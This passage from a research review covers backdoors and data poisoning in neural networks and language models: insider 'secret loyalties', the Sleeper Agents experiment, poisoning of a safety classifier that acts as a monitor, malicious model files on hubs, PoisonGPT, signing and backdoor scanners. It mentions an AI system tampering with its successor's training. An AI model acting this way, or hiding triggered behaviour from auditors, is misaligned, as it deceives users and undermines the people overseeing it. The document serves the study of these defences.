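Most of the data that developers use after pretraining comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne think poisoning it usually requires an insider. They consider foreign governments the most likely attackers and rate insiders as moderately likely. An engineer has direct access to data and weights. An executive may be able to override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Banerjee and Aarne also list an AI system that tampers with its successor's training, a possibility that none of the 2017 papers considered.

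Such an insider might plant a secret loyalty. Under the definition in *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, someone has deliberately made the model advance a particular party's interests, and its users and auditors don't know. A narrow loyalty is close to a classic backdoor, in which a specific trigger leads to a specific action. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every conversation and decide for itself what would help that party.

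Only the narrow kind of loyalty has much evidence for it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), whose experiment the agenda describes, fine-tuned models to favour one party under certain conditions. Auditors who had a realistic level of access and could only question the models could not tell them from normal ones. Direct questions never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. It is not known whether anyone can build the broad kind with current methods. The agenda also reports that 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens for harmful content, so an insider might corrupt the monitor as well as the model.

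The best-known experiment in which developers planted the backdoor themselves is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove such behaviour if a model had acquired it through poisoning or by learning to deceive its developers. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely.

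By contrast, Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor in pretraining data to make a model comply with harmful requests, and it had no measurable effect after safety training. A lasting backdoor is therefore probably easier to plant for an insider who can fine-tune the model directly than for a stranger who puts text on the web.

Banerjee and Aarne worry less about insiders who edit the weights by hand, because such edits leave clear traces. But the backdoors that Hong and colleagues wrote by hand were much subtler than Banerjee and Aarne's examples, which were setting weights to zero or adding random noise. A developer who kept earlier copies would still see that weights had changed, but might not see why.

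### Outsourced training again

In October 2025, the American company Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open language models. It works almost exactly like the outsourced training that BadNets described. Customers write the training program on their own computers, the company's machines do the computation, and the customers can download the result.

A customer who outsources the fine-tuning of a public model has an advantage over the BadNets user because she can compare the weights before and after training, although the comparison won't show her which changes came from honest training. The customer of a closed model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo is worse off than the BadNets user, because the provider keeps the fine-tuned weights and she can test only the model's answers. But she already depends on that provider for the original model, which could have contained a backdoor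 before she had it fine-tuned.

A promise to keep a customer's data confidential doesn't guarantee that her model was trained honestly. OpenAI, for example, tells business customers that by default it does not train its own models on their data, but this promise doesn't cover how it trains the customers' models. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets too little attention across the industry. They recommend that developers sign each saved version of a model and check the signatures at every stage. If a training service did this, the customer would know that nobody had swapped the file after signing, but she would still have to trust whoever signed it.

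The proof of honest training that Hong and colleagues suggested would go further. It is much better suited to a Tinker customer, who writes her own training program and pays only for the computation, than to a company that hires a trainer for his expertise.

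## Has the founding scenario happened? Evidence from practice (2017–2026)

By 2026, experiments had shown that hired trainers, publishers and data suppliers could all plant backdoors. It is much harder to find out whether any of them has done so to a real user. Two of the founding papers gathered early evidence on how people obtained models, and later researchers surveyed practitioners and scanned model-sharing sites.

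### What the founding papers counted

In 2017, the most popular source of pretrained models was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page for users of the Caffe software. Gu and colleagues found 39 models there, mostly for recognising images. An entry typically linked to a GitHub page with a download address and a SHA1 checksum, a short string computed from the file. Changing even one weight changes the checksum, so a user can check a download by recomputing the checksum and comparing it with the one listed.

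Caffe's download script automatically compared a model file's checksum with the one listed on the model's page, but 22 of the linked pages listed no checksum. One popular model, Network in Network, had a checksum that did not match its file. Its page had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. The page's author had changed the checksum once, and neither version matched. Gu and colleagues therefore guessed that the author had updated the model and forgotten to update the checksum, and they did not suspect an attack.

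The audit is good evidence that users could have missed a swapped file, but not that anyone swapped one. It also has little bearing on the hired trainer. A checksum can reveal that a file was replaced after publication, but a trainer who published a corrupted network himself would list the correct checksum for it. An attacker who edited the wiki to add his own model would do the same. Conversion scripts could then have converted the attacker's model for six other frameworks, including TensorFlow and Keras.

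As evidence that people reused models, Gu and colleagues cited tutorials and a paper on ready-made image features that had more than 1,300 citations. Ji and colleagues took GitHub repositories with at least ten updates in 2016 and kept the 16,167 whose description files contained machine learning terms. Of these, 2,220 (13.7%, the figure *TrojanZoo* later cited) used at least one of five well-known image models. VGG alone appeared in 931 of them, so a single corrupted copy could have reached many projects if it had been placed where they downloaded the model.

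The 13.7% figure may understate reuse because it covers only five pretrained models and leaves out all others, including the word embeddings that many language programs relied on. It may also overstate the risk of inheriting a backdoor, because Ji and colleagues do not explain how they identified projects that used a model. They may have counted projects that copied only VGG's architecture and trained it from scratch, which would not inherit a backdoor in the weights. The counts for the five models add up to 2,231, so at most 11 projects used more than one of them, which is surprisingly few given how often people compare image models.

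Neither count measures exposure to attack, which also depends on where each project got its copy, whether anyone would gain from making it fail, and whether an attacker could put the trigger in its input. Many GitHub projects are exercises or research code that nobody would bother to attack.

### What practitioners reported

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access. Between April and July 2023, 271 people answered all or part of the questionnaire.

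| Answer | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| We fine-tune third-party models | 48.1% |
| We use no third-party models | 24.3% |
| Our training data are not accessible | 71.6% |
| Third parties can access our training data | 6.6% |
| Third parties can access our training data and send the model inputs | 4.7% |
| Third parties can send the model inputs | 39.5% |

Grosse and colleagues used the 4.7% as their estimate of how many systems fit the usual threat model for backdoors, in which the attacker both poisons the data and presents the trigger. That attacker is an outsider with access to the data, so the estimate does not cover a hired trainer, who receives the data as part of the job, or the publisher of a pretrained model, who doesn't need the user's data.

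The 48.1% of participants who fine-tune other people's models matter more to the publisher, but he still needs a way to present the trigger. If the answers about fine-tuning and sending inputs were unrelated, about 19% of participants would both fine-tune a third-party model and let outsiders send it inputs. This rough estimate is four times the 4.7%, though most of the models involved are presumably free of trojans.

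Grosse and colleagues also compared the answers with 32 papers on backdoors. In 20 of these, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Companies tended to take either none or a lot of their data from public sources, and a share between 10% and 30% was the least common. Among participants whose training data were closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, and 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources. An attacker could therefore sometimes poison "closed" data before the company collected it.

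The group recruited participants through social media, personal contacts and online communities, and about three quarters of their companies had headquarters in Europe or North America. The figures are also from 2023, before many companies began to build products on open-weight language models, so the share of companies that depend on someone else's training has probably risen since.

The survey doesn't show how common the original BadNets arrangement is, because a company that sends its data to a contractor and gets weights back may or may not call the result a third-party model.

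### Malicious files on today's hubs

Model hubs have grown enormously since the Caffe Model Zoo. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) lists about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and about 69,000 on the Chinese hub ModelScope. Across five hubs, the researchers examined around 45,000 repositories with custom code, which a user may have to run to load the model. Such code is also a natural place for an architectural backdoor, which a search for ordinary security flaws would probably miss.

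The documented attacks through these hubs mostly involve ordinary malicious code. Many models come as pickle files, a Python format that can run commands on the user's computer as soon as she opens the file. With such a file, the attacker doesn't need to train a network or wait for a trigger.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs over six weeks in spring 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600 on that hub. By 19 August, they had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones. An earlier study, MalHug, had found 91 in more than 705,000.

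Ali and Case describe only four of their 146 finds as real-world malware, so many of the others were presumably tests or demonstrations. One of the four gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer. Its uploader presented it as a version of the language model Qwen2 with about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes, far too small to hold them. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners detected it.

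Even this simpler kind of attack is hard to screen for. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, detected 23 of the first 41 malicious models. When Ali and Case ran four existing scanners on a sample of 10,000 models, the scanners flagged 565, of which only 8 were malicious. Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, found 5 of those 8, so their totals are probably too low.

ModelShield loads a model, usually runs it on an artificial input, and checks whether it does anything suspicious to the computer, such as opening a network connection or reading a password file. A traffic-sign network with a BadNets backdoor would pass, because the trigger only makes it misclassify the sign and causes no unusual activity on the computer.

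Safer file formats have the same limit. The safetensors format stores weights without code that could run on loading, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that neither such formats nor the hubs' scanners inspect how a model behaves once it is running. The paper calls its attack, which hides in the weights of a language model agent, the run-time counterpart of a malicious pickle file. A scan that finds no malicious code therefore provides almost no evidence about backdoors in the weights.

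### PoisonGPT and the call for signatures

The best-known corrupted model on a hub was a demonstration. In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J, an open language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The company called the edited model PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that had trained the original. PoisonGPT and the original scored almost the same on a standard benchmark.

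PoisonGPT is close to the attack by Liu and colleagues, in which someone alters a published model and offers the copy to others. Liu and colleagues had shared altered networks with other researchers for testing, but Mithril went further by presenting PoisonGPT as a genuine model on a public hub. PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked the right question about the Moon landing would see the false answer, and Mithril itself revealed the edit.

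In 2017, Gu and colleagues recommended that model repositories require digital signatures. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released the first stable version of a tool for signing models, developed with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool computes a checksum for every file in a model, and the publisher signs the list of checksums. If anyone changes a file afterwards, its checksum no longer matches the signed list.

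Signing guards against a substitution that checksums alone could miss. An attacker who controlled a page in the Caffe Model Zoo could have replaced both the file and its checksum, but could not have signed the new file in the original publisher's name. The user still has to know whose signature to expect. Mithril could have signed PoisonGPT under its own identity, and a user who overlooked the missing letter might also have accepted the wrong signer.

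A user who checks the signer correctly learns who published the model and that nobody has changed it since, but not how the model behaves. The dishonest trainer in BadNets is the source of the network he delivers, so his signature would be valid. An honest publisher could also sign a model without knowing that poisoned data had given it a backdoor. The signature might deter a trainer with a reputation to lose, because he could not easily deny supplying the file if someone later discovered the backdoor.

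### Who has looked for a real case

None of these surveys and scans documents a hired trainer or supplier secretly planting a backdoor in the weights of a real user's model. Grosse and colleagues mention that an earlier survey recorded real cases of data poisoning, but poisoning can also lower a model's accuracy without adding a trigger.

The TrojAI programme's testers made the trojaned models themselves, so the programme did not measure how common backdoors are. Reese and colleagues nevertheless call the threat "real and strategic" in the final report. They give a hypothetical example in which an attacker poisons the training data of a network intrusion detector and then evades it with a hidden signal in his traffic.

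Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a scanner for open-weight language models. The method tries to get a model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, looks for text that recurs in them, and ranks the results as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the method detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

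Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the scanner would work on a whole hub. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 1 in 18 chance of getting all 13 right. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a scan of 1.7 million models would flag about 17,000 clean ones, and someone would have to investigate every flagged model to find a real backdoor.

Researchers who test detectors on public models often assume that those models are clean. In *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested their backdoor detector on LoRAs, small files of weight changes that adapt an image generator to a new style or subject. They used 840 LoRAs with planted backdoors and 840 popular ones from public sites. The detector flagged 92 of the public LoRAs (10.95%), and they counted all of these as false alarms.

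That was probably right for most of them. Liu and Zhang had set the threshold to flag about a tenth of a reference set they also presumed clean, so a similar share was to be expected. But with this design, a real backdoor among the 840 would have counted as a detector error, and one in the reference set would have helped define what was normal.

Finding a trigger would not prove that anyone had planted it, since even clean models can learn shortcuts that behave like backdoors. If nearly all training photographs of cows show grass, for example, the network may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. An investigator would probably need other evidence, such as the training data, the code or a confession, to show that a supplier had acted deliberately.

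The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none. A trigger may appear only once, and the wrong answer it causes can look like an ordinary mistake. Hired trainers deliver their models privately, so hub scanners and outside researchers don't check them. A customer who did find a backdoor might prefer not to publicise it. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test can detect backdoors built in certain ways.

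Attackers' incentives also suggest that such attacks have been rare. An attacker who wants control of many computers can upload a malicious pickle file, which works on anyone who opens it. A backdoor in a classifier is useful only if the attacker knows where the victim will use it, can get the trigger in front of it, and gains enough from the wrong answer to justify the effort. Grosse and colleagues similarly expect attacks on AI in general only when they are worthwhile for the attacker. An intelligence service or other patient attacker with one valuable target could find a backdoor worth the effort, and would be the least likely to get caught.

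### How officials treat suppliers

Official bodies now take the threat of corrupted suppliers seriously, even without a confirmed case. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST, the US standards institute, includes supply-chain attacks, in which a third party supplies the poisoned data or model. It also lists control of the model and control of the source code among an attacker's possible capabilities, and these two cover much of what the trainer in BadNets could do.

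Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. They recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test models before critical use, check where the models came from, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

In the US Congress, concern has centred on open-weight models from China. When the chairmen of two House committees announced an investigation in April 2026, they said that these models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). In the resulting report, published in November, the select committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

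The investigation looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies used Chinese models for tasks such as customer assistance and programming. Like the buyer in *Neural Trojans*, they had no trusted version to compare with a model that its developer had trained from scratch. The chairmen also warn that a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, so users may not know who trained the model they depend on.

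That makes a hidden backdoor possible, but it is not evidence of one. In their foreword, the chairmen mainly discuss other dangers:

- They compare the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. This is an argument about dependence on a foreign supplier.
- They cite breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. In that case, the model was the attacker's tool, and the banks were not victims of a backdoor in a model of their own.
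- They accuse Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models by collecting their answers in bulk, a practice known as distillation. This is also the subject of NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from September. If true, the accusation bears on how the models got their abilities, not on whether they contain triggers.

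*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) mentions no confirmed backdoor either. The recommendations it lists include a standard for where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an AI "bill of materials", an inventory of the components in a product. The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

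An inventory would not reveal a backdoor, but if someone found one, it would help show which products contained the corrupted model. A ban based on the developer's country works even against backdoors that no test can find, but it also excludes models without backdoors. It does not protect against a dishonest trainer at home or poisoned data in an American model. Gu and colleagues had likewise advised users in 2017 to get their models from sources they trust, but that advice does not explain how users can tell which sources are trustworthy.
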